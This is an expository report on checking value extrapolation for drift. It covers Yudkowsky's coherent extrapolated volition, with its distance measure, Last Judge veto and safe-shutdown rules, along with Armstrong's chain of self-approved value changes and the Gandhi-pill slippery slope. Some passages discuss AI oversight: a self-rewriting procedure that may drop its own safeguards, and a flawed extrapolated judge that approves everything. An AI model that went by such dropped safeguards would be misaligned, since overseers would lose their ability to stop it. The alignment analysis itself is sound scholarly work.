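# Checking value extrapolation for drift away from the original person

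## What it means to check value extrapolation partway

Value extrapolation is the attempt to work out what a person would value if they had more knowledge, more time to reason, or a character closer to the one they wish they had. Moral philosophers since John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century have used versions of the idea to explain what is good for someone. More recently, AI researchers have proposed it as a goal for very powerful AI systems, because what people ask for is often a poor guide to what would help them.

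Value extrapolation usually runs through many stages. A person learns something, which changes what they look into next, which changes their views, and so on until somebody reads off the values at the end. Those values may have little to do with the person who started, even if no single step was alarming. Checking the process before it finishes is an obvious precaution, but it is much less clear who should check and what they should compare the partial result with.

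"Value extrapolation" has a second meaning in AI research. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses it to mean extending a goal to situations where the features that once defined it no longer occur together, as when heart transplants made it possible to survive a stopped heart. This report uses the first meaning, the development of a person's own values.

### From a wrong guess to a different person

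*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early proposal for what a powerful AI should aim at, describes a man named Fred who faces two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Most people would say that Fred "really" wants box B, without noticing that they had extrapolated anything. They have imagined a Fred who knows one more fact and asked what he would choose.

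This extrapolation is easy to check because we can open both boxes and let Fred look. He still wants a diamond and has only changed his belief about a box, and he is there to confirm the result.

If Fred is instead a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, he would need years of education, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps a better brain before he could say what he wants the code of a safe AI to look like. Different futures would produce Freds who wrote different programs. Yudkowsky asks, but does not answer, whether today's Fred would recognize any of these later Freds, who have rejected so many of his people's beliefs.

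In another example, one of Fred's values changes, not just his knowledge. Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and says he must because Steve hurts people. Examining Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalization. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If his hatred were reduced, Fred would give up the plan and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense.

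That seems right, but the later Fred's horror cannot be the whole reason. In the reverse case, Fred's hatred grows, his scruple fades, and a later Fred looks back on the scruple with equal horror. The two histories look much alike from the end. They differ because a hope Fred already had at the beginning favors only one of them.

In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle (1999) describes cases between the easy ones and the hard ones. Someone wants a wrench only because they wrongly think it will do the job. Cathy would love a cat but falsely believes she is allergic. Dave is lonely and has never considered that a cat would be good company. Someone else has no wish to go to the opera but would come to love it, perhaps only after some training. A shy person would enjoy performing if they were less shy. If we correct the first of these people, it is hard to see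 why we should refuse to correct the next. Yet the same reasoning leads to the person one would be after becoming a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi. At some point in this series we stop correcting a person's mistakes and start replacing the person, but no single example marks that point.

### Why anyone would extrapolate

People's present wishes can fail them by their own standards, so leaving those wishes alone is not necessarily safer. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* gives examples. Out of ignorance, Alfred devotes himself to the happiness of a puppy that is actually an unconscious robot. Ernesto is trapped under a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He can't face doing it because of weakness of will, though on calm reflection he would want himself to. Francene has inconsistent preferences. She prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles,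 and Los Angeles to New York, so she pays for each trade and ends up where she started.

Freezing present values also becomes a problem over long periods. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of ancient Greeks who ask a superintelligent machine for glorious deaths in battle. Few people today would want a machine that still followed those instructions.

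These examples differ in how much they leave for a checker to do. Alfred's mistake has one correction, while Francene's has three. She can break her circle by reversing any one of her three preferences, and each choice gives a different ranking that keeps the other two. Carlsmith stipulates that she would settle on New York first and Los Angeles last. If a checker instead found her with San Francisco first and New York last, counting the preferences she had kept would not show that ranking to be less faithful.

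The philosophical view behind most of these proposals is *idealizing subjectivism*. Carlsmith defines it roughly as follows: a thing is valuable for a person if, and because, that person would have certain attitudes toward it (desiring it, endorsing it, caring about it) after some idealizing procedure. The procedure might supply full information or vivid imagination, or remove inconsistencies and unwanted desires. "Because" means that the idealized person's caring about the thing makes it valuable for the original person, rather than revealing that it was valuable all along. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, lists Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton among the many philosophers who have developed or endorsed accounts of this kind. One reason Sobel offers for these accounts is that only a desire formed with an accurate picture of a thing is a desire for the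 thing itself. For example, a woman desperate to marry her high school sweetheart, with whom she would be miserable, wants the marriage as she falsely pictures it. Carlsmith, who has held the view as a best guess, doubts that it can supply an authoritative standard.

A second idea, *reflective equilibrium*, describes how the reasoning might go. It is the state a person reaches by adjusting particular judgments and general principles to each other until they fit, a method Rawls introduced into moral philosophy. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong, and also that one may lie to save a life, has to give up or amend one belief. In the narrow version, the person looks for principles that match their initial judgments and makes only small repairs. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories from psychology or economics, and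 may give up any judgment. Philosophers disagree about what status the initial judgments keep, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Catherine Elgin gives them a presumption in their favor, which ties the process to something outside itself. Michael DePaul allows a person to abandon them through a conversion, say to the outlook of Marx or Nietzsche.

So reaching equilibrium shows that a person's views fit together at that stage, but not how far they have moved from the original ones. Rawls granted that the course of reflection might affect where even a single person ends up, and there is some evidence for this. The encyclopedia cites an experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) in which the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

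### Stages, steps and judges

Let V0 be the original person at stage 0, V1 the next version, and so on to Vn, whose values the process delivers. The step from each version to the next can be a fact learned, an argument heard or a trait altered. A partway check examines a stage before Vn, or a step on the way there, and it needs a judge. The boxes case has one step, and V0 can judge the outcome at once. The hunter-gatherer case may have thousands of steps, and the choice of judge matters a great deal.

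In a **local check**, each version judges the next: V0 judges V1, V1 judges V2, and so on. This is attractive because the judge is close enough to its successor to understand it. But a local check can miss drift that accumulates over many steps. Suppose every version accepts a successor who keeps 95 percent of its concerns, and the losses are random. After fifty approved steps, the expected share of V0's concerns remaining is 0.95 to the fiftieth power, or about 8 percent.

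An **anchored check** has V0 judge every stage, or compares every stage with a fixed record of what V0 valued, so that accumulated change shows up. But V0 lacks knowledge, which is the reason for extrapolating, and the check will raise false alarms whenever growth looks strange to V0. This problem may be hard to fix because, as Noggle points out, to hold something as a value is to think it really is valuable, so people tend to assume that an ideal version of themselves would agree. If V0 learns that V40 has dropped one of V0's deepest commitments, V0 will probably conclude that the process went wrong. The check can also give false reassurance if V40 has drifted but still describes its views in words that V0 likes. Using a written record avoids some of the effects of V0's moods and blind spots on the day of the check, but the record doesn't cover questions that its author never considered.

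In a **backward check**, a later version judges an earlier one, or the process that led from one to the other. Later versions usually know more, and in the story of Steve, the later Fred sees the plan for what it was. The weakness is self-ratification, in which a process is judged good by the values it produced. Carlsmith argues that self-ratification is too easy to achieve. Anyone able to brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make them remember the brainwashing as the day they discovered the truth.

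Backward checks are still useful, because a late stage's disapproval of the process is much stronger evidence of drift than its approval is of improvement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 99 percent of late stages that had truly improved would approve of how they came about, and that 95 percent of those that had drifted would also approve. Approval would then raise the odds of improvement by a factor of only 1.04, while disapproval would raise the odds of drift by a factor of five.

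A **process check** examines how the values changed, such as through evidence and argument or through threats and manipulation, regardless of where they ended up. One possible test, which Carlsmith discusses, is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could talk you into anything, his talking you into a particular view is no reason to favor it. But people also grow attached to whichever hometown and family they happen to have, and hardly anyone regards that as manipulation.

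Some worrying influences depend on content. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would have this effect on them too would call the book brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards. A process check that looks for lies and fallacies would find none. It could also pass two runs that present the same facts and arguments in a different order, even though they might end with different values.

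### Telling drift from growth

Drift is change that makes later stages stop tracking what the original person cared about, while growth is change that corrects or develops it. Either can produce a late stage that disagrees with V0, so disagreement alone doesn't show which one occurred. The Arbital entry suggests identifying improvements by their causes, such as new facts, a wider set of arguments or better self-understanding. The novel is a problem for this kind of process check.

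The central difficulty is deciding how much V0's opinion should count. If V0's present verdicts were the final standard, extrapolation would be pointless, because only V0's existing view would be certain to pass. But if those verdicts count for nothing, no change is drift, because there is nothing to drift from. Noggle meets the same dilemma in the theory of well-being. A theory that uses uncorrected desires gives wrong answers about the wrench and the cat, while one that idealizes without limit relies on a being so unlike the actual person that its preferences need not matter to that person at all.

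Noggle responds by distinguishing the commitments at the core of a self, on which much else depends, from most beliefs and wants, which lie nearer the edge. We may correct the edge freely as long as the core doesn't change. As a rule for checking, this is an anchored check that uses only the core as its anchor, and it handles the clear cases well. A cat serves Dave's existing wish for company, while the neo-Nazi opposes nearly everything the original person stood for.

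It does less well when concerns within the core itself conflict. Noggle discusses the philosopher Connie Rosati's example of a man who has built his life on Ayn Rand's defense of selfishness, but is lonely and badly wants friends. He may have to give up one of these central concerns. Noggle answers that the parts of the core not in question can supply the criteria for deciding, much as sailors rebuild a ship at sea plank by plank.

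This is persuasive for one repair, but over a long series of repairs the comparison counts against the proposal, because sailors who replace one plank at a time can end up with no original planks. If each revision is checked only against the rest of the core as it is at that moment, the anchored check becomes a local one again. Keeping a record of the original planks would prevent that, but it would again raise the question of how much authority the record should have. Noggle accepts that there is no sharp line between core and edge, and that questions about what is good for this person shade into questions about what kind of person to be.

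Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. They would instead judge a late stage by whether it tracks the truth, and would see no value in resemblance to V0 for its own sake. If V0 is a contented slaveholder, the process may be working as it should even if V0 finds a late stage monstrous. Sobel reports an analogy from the realist David Enoch. It makes sense to charge the battery in your watch because there is a correct time that the watch might get wrong. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, there would be nothing to improve. Enoch concludes that it is hard to give a reason for idealizing a person's desires unless those desires also aim at an independent truth.

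Sobel replies that even a subjectivist can be right or wrong about what each option would be like. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers clean the taster's palate and vary the order of the flavors, and they can do this without any view about which flavor ought to win. But I find no reason in this reply to think that it removes drift, because an accurate picture of the options doesn't settle which of two possible tasters, V0 or V40, should choose.

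The realist also has a practical problem, because nobody can compare V40 directly with the moral truth. V0's objections can still be evidence that something went wrong, but they are weaker evidence on subjects where V0 was a poor judge, so the realist has to rely more on checks of the process. A realist and a subjectivist could therefore run the same checks on the slaveholder's successors, agree on every result, and still disagree about whether the slaveholder's horror at V40 counts against V40.

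## Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition and its measure of distance

Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to carry people a long way from where they started, and his 2004 proposal includes some precautions: a rough measure of how far a result lies from the present person, a rule that gives distant results less power, and possibly a human veto at the end. He wrote the proposal as a goal for a superintelligent AI acting for all of humanity, so much of it is about combining the wishes of billions of people. But the AI would have to extrapolate people before combining their wishes, so we can ask how well the precautions would work for one person.

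The proposal separates a person's *decision*, which is what they actually choose, from their *volition*, which is what they would choose after extrapolation. Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B. Yudkowsky uses the term *dynamic* for the procedure that gets from one to the other, and warns that calling a procedure's result someone's volition doesn't make it so. For example, someone could imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant, read a message in its waving leaves, and call that Fred's volition.

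### Four ways of changing Fred

The AI imagines Fred with four changes. One is that he knows more, such as which box holds the diamond. Another is that he thinks faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might think for another week and see a simple way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.

Fred also becomes more the person he wishes he were, and this change makes him give up his plan to kill Steve. Finally, he has "grown up farther together" with everyone else. The AI has to predict how people would influence one another, since nobody's views develop in isolation.

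The AI first asks which of his desires Fred wants it to count, and then asks what the extrapolated Fred wants. Fred can leave out his hatred if he is ashamed of it, but if he is proud of it, he could presumably leave out his scruples. The first question therefore protects only the values that Fred already prefers to have.

Becoming a better person by one's own standards is probably the change most likely to have unexpected results. Yudkowsky notes that if Fred is unsure what kind of person he wants to be, that one uncertainty may affect millions of other decisions. But becoming a better person can also resolve uncertainty. Someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

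### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky defines three quantities that describe an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability. If the AI can predict only a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas has spread. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If you would refuse a banana when you had one and complain when you didn't, your volition is muddled.

*Distance* has two parts. It measures how hard it would be to explain the result to your present self, and also how far the AI reached the result by "firm steps". Yudkowsky gives it four grades:

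- **Ground zero** is your actual decision.
- **Short distance** is a result you would readily agree with if someone explained it.
- **Medium distance** is a result that would take long education and argument, after which it would seem "massively obvious in retrospect".
- **Long distance** is a result your present self would find "blankly incomprehensible", as opposed to outrageous or annoying.

Fred's change of heart about Steve is at medium distance. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely edited their own minds, we would put it at short distance, like the diamond case. So the distance depends on both how much has changed and what the present person is used to.

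Yudkowsky wants the AI to keep a running total of distance, always measured from the present self, however small the separate steps are. You can ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, and then ask that wiser self for a better definition, "keeping track of the increasing distance". He compares this to climbing a mountain from the foothills of your current self, with no hook hanging from the sky to lift you to the top.

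In everyday life, Yudkowsky would extrapolate another person's volition only a short distance. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, his answer is final, because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering for someone else's good. Yudkowsky makes exceptions, such as for parents and children, and thinks a superintelligent AI needs different precautions.

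### A strong "stop" and a weak "do this"

As distance grows, a future self quickly loses the power to tell people today what to do, but keeps much of its power to stop them from doing something. Spread and muddle have the same uneven effect. In Yudkowsky's example, our unimaginably distant selves have an 80 percent probability of placing a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason we could understand. He thinks this is probably a good reason to prevent people today from destroying existing cheesecakes, but may not be a good reason to encourage them to fill their lives with cheesecake.

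Yudkowsky gives no rates, but invented ones show how the rule could work. Suppose "do this" loses half its force with each unit of distance, and "stop" loses a tenth. If each has an 80 percent probability, both start at 0.8. After ten units, the request for more cheesecake has a force of about 0.0008, while the objection to destroying it has a force of about 0.28. An AI that acted on any "do this" above 0.5 and any "stop" above 0.2 would ignore the request but heed the objection.

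This seems sensible when we don't know whether a distant self has drifted or grown. If it has drifted into a pointless obsession with cheesecake, the result is that some desserts are protected needlessly. If it has grown, we can still hear its objections. Yudkowsky wants the AI to look far enough ahead to discover which of our normal practices later generations will condemn as we condemn slavery. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

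But a prohibition can also do great harm. Suppose the distant self has come to think that pain is sacred and objects to all anesthesia. The proposal offers some protection, because the AI needs more agreement to rule out a wide set of futures than a narrow one, and a ban on anesthesia would rule out a great many. But it is hard to measure how wide a set of futures is. An apparent veto such as "Stop letting people die of old age" would rule out nearly all the futures we would otherwise expect, so obeying it means steering into the few without such deaths.

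Yudkowsky sets a separate rule for what he calls *chaos*, which spread and muddle both increase. When chaos is too high, the AI must leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or carry out a controlled shutdown rather than guess. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the whole attempt must "fail visibly and safely". Where the uncertainty comes from decisions that people haven't made yet, the AI should keep the options open and wait for people to decide.

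Yudkowsky's description of chaos doesn't include distance. A process that drifted steadily toward one clear, consistent goal would have little spread or muddle, so it wouldn't trigger a shutdown. The only warning would be its distance, which weakens the result's influence but doesn't stop the process.

### A process that may rewrite itself

The programmers will make mistakes, and Yudkowsky doesn't want humanity to live with those mistakes forever. So he asks the programmers only for a first procedure that is good enough to work out what people would want in its place. That might be a better way of extrapolating volition, a constitution, or no AI at all.

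This freedom creates a problem for his safeguards. In a passage he added after changing his mind, he demotes the rules about influence, including the one about "stop" and "do this", to guesses about a pleasant future society. He argues that if changing the first procedure required broad compromise, people might never escape that requirement, since they would have to compromise on how to escape it. The rules might still appear in the first procedure, but only if they don't make it too hard to replace. The restraint on distant selves could then be missing when the AI chooses its own successor, which is probably when drift would do the most damage.

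He also accepts that the starting procedure may determine where the process ends. Different satisfactory definitions of volition may lead to different "self-consistent attractors", end points that are each best by their own standard, or they may all lead to much the same place. The AI could check whether one possibility stands out, but if several remain, Yudkowsky is content with any that gives people a good place to live. He adds that a chance event, such as a bird chirping outside the programmers' window, might also change the future of the species.

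That may be a reasonable attitude to the fate of humanity, which has no single correct future. It is less reassuring for Fred, who wants to know which end point develops *his* values. Each extrapolated Fred would approve of his own values, so their approval doesn't show which one that is.

Bill Hibbard, an early critic, thought the process might never settle. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he also objects to computing a "final" volition in advance and prefers an AI that keeps interacting with people. Living people could then object along the way, but they would be changing too, partly because of what the AI had already done, so their approval after fifty years would be the approval of V50.

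### What distance fails to measure

Yudkowsky called his three quantities "ad hoc" and said he expected to replace them with something more elegant. He gave no formula for any of them. This matters mainly because the grades leave out an important case and so don't always sort results correctly.

A clear case of drift can fall outside Yudkowsky's short, medium and long distances. Suppose a later Fred thinks that hatred is an excellent reason to kill. Present Fred understands this view but finds it outrageous, and no honest argument would ever persuade him. The result isn't at short distance, because he doesn't readily agree, or at medium distance, because it would never become obvious to him. It isn't at long distance either, because he understands it.

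If years of indoctrination *would* make Fred accept it, the same result might count as medium distance, like his giving up the plan to kill Steve. But the Fred who finds a medium-distance result obvious "in retrospect" has already been through the education, so at this distance the measure relies on his judgment rather than present Fred's.

A long distance can result from deep insight as well as from drift, and the measure treats both the same way. The hunter-gatherer Fred would find the code of a safe AI incomprehensible even if it were exactly what he needed. A distant self that has learned something true and useful therefore gets no more power to prescribe an action than one that has drifted for the same length of time.

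Yudkowsky suggests a partial answer when he discusses handing the world to a volition that nobody today could understand. He can imagine doing so, but he would want a reason he could understand: "Otherwise it is hard for me to remember why I care." On this view, V0 has to understand why the process deserves trust, but not the result it produces.

So a lot depends on the "firm steps", which Yudkowsky doesn't define. If a step is firm when the AI can predict it confidently, then effective brainwashing counts as a firm step. His companion article on LessWrong, an online forum, offers a better test. It uses standards that we would endorse to separate valid arguments from things that merely change our minds, such as rotating spiral patterns that in effect hack a human brain. It also ties what is right to the extrapolation of the actual present person. If you imagine a pill that makes you want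 to kill people, you should conclude that your new self would want to do wrong, not that killing would become right.

This rules out spirals and pills, but a series of real improvements can still end far from where it began. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gives an example in *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010). He gave a reasoning program a set of inconsistent beliefs and had it replace them one at a time with beliefs that fitted the rest better. Sometimes the program ended with beliefs very different from the original ones, even though there was a consistent set fairly close to them.

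The same thing could happen to a person who has promised to keep a friend's secret and believes both that promises always bind and that lying is always wrong. One exception to the rule about lying might resolve the conflict. But she could instead decide that promises bind less than she thought, then revise her view of loyalty to match, then her view of friendship. Each repair removes a conflict with her other beliefs. Goertzel's experiment shows that a series of locally sensible repairs can miss a nearby solution, though he gives no figures for how often this happened and grants that the experiment isn't the same as Yudkowsky's proposal. Stuart Armstrong's later example, in which approved steps lead to a rejected result, illustrates this weakness more sharply.

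Goertzel's alternative measures distance directly. It looks for a set of goals and beliefs that is consistent, compact, supported by evidence, and as similar as possible on average to what people hold now. To compute how far a candidate had moved, someone would have to choose a similarity measure. They would also have to decide how much weight to give similarity relative to consistency or evidence. Goertzel suspects that Yudkowsky's proposal would need similar choices if someone made it precise, and that whether Fred "really" wants to marry a woman named Susie might depend on a single weighting. He also expects his own method to preserve more of humanity's bad traits, because it stays close to people's current goals and beliefs.

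### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky also considers having the programmers appoint a *Last Judge*, a living person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no before anyone sets the AI irrevocably in motion. He isn't sure that the finished theory would require one. But when a questioner worries that the process could do terrible things, he answers that the outcome must first pass the Last Judge or whatever verification the theory calls for.

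The judge may stop the process but not correct it. In Yudkowsky's words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If the judge says no, the programmers may try another definition, though Yudkowsky thinks needing more than three tries would show incompetence. Choosing among three outcomes gives the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-two logarithm of three). Choosing among sixteen would give them four bits.

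A Last Judge could catch a gross failure, such as a plan to fill the solar system with paperclips, which almost anyone would reject. Drift would be much harder to catch, because a good future would also contain things that horrify people today. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 looking at America in 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake if it led there. A judge from 1800 might therefore have rejected moral growth, but a more tolerant judge, who expects wisdom to look strange, might approve nonsense produced by a faulty model of the people involved.

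The judge also sees the outcome without the stages that led to it, and a yes or no can't show which step went wrong. Yudkowsky is wary of showing people more. He guesses that even displaying a running system's internal reasoning to humanity "would hurt us", because we should invent our own philosophies. People who always asked their extrapolated selves for answers might eventually have no other way of finding them, and then extrapolating those people would produce nothing new.

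In his later account, on Arbital, he keeps the single judge who gives a one-bit answer. To prevent any other information from reaching the programmers, he suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. He illustrates the trade-off with the ancient Greeks, who may reject a good future for its lack of glorious deaths in battle if they look at the result, but may have their world turned into paperclips by a programming error if they virtuously refuse to look. Looking inside the process is also dangerous because the simulated future may contain ideas or images that can take over the inspector's mind.

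Repeated vetoes also create a problem that the limit of three tries doesn't fully explain. Arbital warns that if a project needed a dozen attempts, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden, since the judge would have rejected the attempts with visible flaws.

Arbital's account drops much of the earlier method for tracking drift, including spread, muddle, distance and the rule about "stop" and "do this". Instead, the AI extrapolates everyone on Earth, then separately extrapolates the project's contributors, and the extrapolated contributors vote to accept or reject the first result. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people that would disregard others if they had unchecked power. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely. Yudkowsky now regards the scheme as too difficult for a first advanced AI.

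Extrapolated judges may understand the result better than a present-day human would, but they could have the same flaws as the result. Thomas Cederborg examines this danger in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, which considers an off switch held by an extrapolated person. In one of his cases, the procedure rests on a mistake about what a human mind is, so it produces something that isn't an extrapolated human. This being knows about the mistake but approves everything, because it feels that it has no business interfering with what humans have started.

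Requiring the judge to approve of the procedure that created it could make matters worse. Cederborg imagines a possible result called Dave, who approves of an extrapolation only if it produces Dave. The requirement strongly favors minds like his. If every reasonable extrapolation of a person would object to a procedure with this bias, the requirement would exclude them all. Dave could then end up representing that person because the person's better-developed selves dislike minds like his.

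Extrapolating the judge further might help it notice such a flaw, but Cederborg points out that the added insight could also change the judge's outlook so much that the original person could not understand it. He thinks there is no objectively correct distance at which to stop.

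## A chain of approved steps that the first self rejects

Goertzel's program moved far from its starting beliefs through repairs that each made sense at the time. In *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined something similar happening to his own values. He was objecting to Yudkowsky's proposal, particularly the "extrapolated" part, and saw no reason to trust even his own extrapolated volition.

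### From altruism to valuable rocks

Armstrong numbers his stages from one, so Armstrong 1 is V0. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more. Armstrong 2 has these changes and wants to go further, so he makes himself perfectly altruistic toward humans and kinder to animals. Armstrong 3 can't see why a human should count for more than an animal, so he extends equal concern to every sentient creature.

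Armstrong 4 worries that nobody has defined sentience clearly, so he extends his concern to all living things. But viruses blur the line between living and non-living, so Armstrong 5 decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. Armstrong 6 reflects that there may be art in anything, so he makes himself value everything. Armstrong 7 is in turmoil because animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks. He concludes that he should try to destroy all life and create a static world for the objects that remain.

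Armstrong claims only that a chain of approved steps could lead to a result the first self rejects. He argues that we may trust the person we want to be to do the right things, but we can't trust that person to want to become the right person, especially after several steps. He compares this to his older idea of a chain of AI systems that vouch for one another. If later values conflict greatly with his initial ones, he wants the initial ones to take priority.

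Armstrong doesn't think Armstrong 7's values deserve authority just because they grew out of Armstrong 1's. He argues that torture could probably make him accept any values, and he wouldn't defer to those. An imaginary opponent objects that Armstrong 1 *wanted* to follow the path that led to Armstrong 7. Armstrong answers that he now knows where the path leads, so he must want a different one. He isn't sure whether to give up some altruism, control over his own motives, or even learning more.

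The opponent is right that torture is different, because a process check would reject it but might pass every step in Armstrong's chain, which involves no threats or lies. Armstrong's answer is itself a small extrapolation, since he revised a wish after learning where it leads. Whenever the wish to be better conflicts with his existing attachments in the chain, he changes the attachments. One reader, Larks, pointed out that reflective equilibrium allows either to be adjusted, and expected it to change a person much less.

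Other readers attacked the reasoning. One, bartimaeus, objected that the lack of a sharp boundary for sentience doesn't make all living things equally sentient. Another, moridinamael, noticed that deciding to value "all worthwhile things" is circular, and thought a more intelligent Armstrong should be quicker to spot this. Armstrongs 4, 5 and 6 all make the mistake of treating a blurred boundary as no boundary, so a process check that looked for this mistake would stop the chain at Armstrong 4.

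When a reader disputed the last step, Armstrong told them to substitute their own example of drift. That reply is fair if the question is whether such chains are possible, but it doesn't show how often careful reasoning would produce one.

### Gandhi's pills

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) gives an example in which the steps don't depend on bad arguments. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses it, even for $1 million, because he is a pacifist and doesn't want people to die.

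Then he gets another offer, of $1 million to take a pill that would make him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. With 99 percent of his reluctance left, Gandhi would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, and he could give the money to charity and perhaps save lives. He takes the pill and gets the same offer again.

The original Gandhi might decide to take five pills, because 95 percent is the lowest level at which he can be sure of keeping to his ideals. But the Gandhi at 95 percent, not the original, decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism and finds the original a bit of a goody-goody. He would be comfortable at 90 percent. The Gandhi at 90 would be comfortable at 85, and eventually he is killing everyone he meets.

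Suppose Gandhi's reluctance starts at 100 points and each pill removes one. Every version of Gandhi accepts a successor one point less reluctant than himself, but the original accepts a total loss of at most five points.

A local check tests whether the latest pill removed more than one point of reluctance. No pill does, so Gandhi takes all hundred and ends with no reluctance and $100 million. An anchored check tests whether the total loss is more than five points. It allows five pills and blocks the sixth, leaving Gandhi with 95 points and $5 million.

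The results differ because approval isn't *transitive*. "Taller than" is transitive because if Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cal, then Ann is taller than Cal. With approval, Gandhi at 100 can accept Gandhi at 95 as a successor, and Gandhi at 95 can accept Gandhi at 90, even though Gandhi at 100 doesn't accept Gandhi at 90. Philosophers of personal identity say such a chain has continuity without connectedness, because neighboring selves are closely linked while the first and last share almost nothing.

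A stricter local check only slows the drift. If each version accepted a loss of just a tenth of a point, Gandhi could still reach zero after a thousand smaller pills. To keep the total loss within five points, the checker would have to limit the loss at each step to five points divided by the number of steps still to come, and perhaps nobody will know that number in advance.

Legal scholars have studied similar chains in politics, where accepting one law makes people readier to accept the next. Volokh (2003) argues in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* that we should ask whether the people who make the later decision are likely to draw a line between a harmless first step and a harmful later one, rather than whether we can draw it, as critics of slippery slope arguments often do. Gandhi can easily set a limit of five pills, but the self who has taken them will decide whether to respect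 it.

Volokh also describes conditions under which slippery slopes are unlikely. If voters are fully rational, have unlimited time, and each have one favorite option and like others less the further they are from it, then passing a mild law won't make a harsh one more popular. Gandhi could meet all these conditions at every moment and still slide down the slope, because each pill changes which option he likes best.

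### The same numbers for a prejudiced man

Suppose instead that a man's prejudice against some group starts at 100 points. He starts working with members of the group, and each month he drops a false belief about them and loses one point of prejudice. Each version of him is comfortable with the next. The original could tolerate losing five points in total, but he would be disgusted to learn that he might one day welcome these people into his family.

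The local check lets him continue until his prejudice is gone, but the anchored check stops him after five months, at 95. It keeps this man from reforming just as it keeps Gandhi from becoming a murderer, and the numbers are the same in both cases.

We could instead ask the original man whether he wants to keep holding false beliefs. If he says no, and his prejudice rests entirely on those beliefs, he has authorized his own reform without realizing it. But some of his hostility may remain after he gives up the false beliefs, and then a checker has to decide whether his original wish to keep it counts.

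### Ways to stop the chain

Yudkowsky responded to Armstrong's post by imagining that he shows the chain to a young AI as an example of what extrapolation shouldn't do. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state a general rule against it. A reader, cousin_it, continued the scene. The human isn't smart enough to answer, so the human asks the AI for an upgrade, and the AI asks for a general rule for which upgrades are safe.

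Readers disagreed about which step to forbid. Manfred chose the first, because someone who didn't know what they were doing would be lucky to get even a few steps right. lukstafi chose the last, because the earlier steps at least had reasons behind them. In Gandhi's case, the sixth pill does the same thing as the fifth, so no rule about single steps could allow the fifth and forbid the sixth. The rule has to refer to the total, so somebody must keep a record of where Gandhi started.

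Carinthium also proposed simulating an argument between the first self and the last. If Armstrong 7 can convince Armstrong 1, Armstrong 7's values are accepted. If Armstrong 4 is the last one who can, the extrapolation goes no further than the point where Armstrong 1 stops being convinced. Viliam_Bur asked how the AI would tell whether Armstrong 1 had been convinced or hypnotized, since Armstrong 7's society might regard hypnosis as the proper way to communicate with lesser beings.

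Carinthium then ruled out any method that the other side would consider brainwashing if it knew all the facts. But khafra replied that deciding which facts are morally relevant is a large part of the original problem. Carinthium also accepted that some racists might never be convinced, and that their extrapolated values might then remain racist.

One advantage of this proposal is that the first self hears reasons, not just a shocking conclusion. But a long argument is also a way of changing someone. If Armstrong 1 gives in after forty hours, a checker would have to ask whether he is still Armstrong 1 or a later stage that the argument created.

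A reader called nigerweiss suggested that the AI treat any change in a person's values as an action whose consequences include all the further changes the AI predicts will follow. If the present person dislikes where these lead, the AI doesn't make the first change. This would prevent Armstrong's chain from starting. But nigerweiss saw that a profound racist would never accept losing his racism, even if he lost it through better information and fewer biases.

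Gandhi would also lose money under this rule. If he foresees that taking one pill will lead him to take a hundred, he has to refuse the first and the $1 million he would get for becoming someone almost indistinguishable from himself. Volokh calls this kind of loss the "slippery slope inefficiency", in which people reject a good measure because they fear what it will lead others to do.

As a compromise, nigerweiss proposed allowing only two or three steps between a person and their extrapolated self. Three steps would take Armstrong as far as Armstrong 4, who values all sentient creatures equally but has no plans to destroy life on behalf of rocks. However, limiting the number of steps doesn't limit their size, and a single large pill could change a person as much as a hundred small ones. The proposal would also let the extrapolated self change the limit later. If each third self can grant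 three more steps, the check is local again, with longer gaps between inspections.

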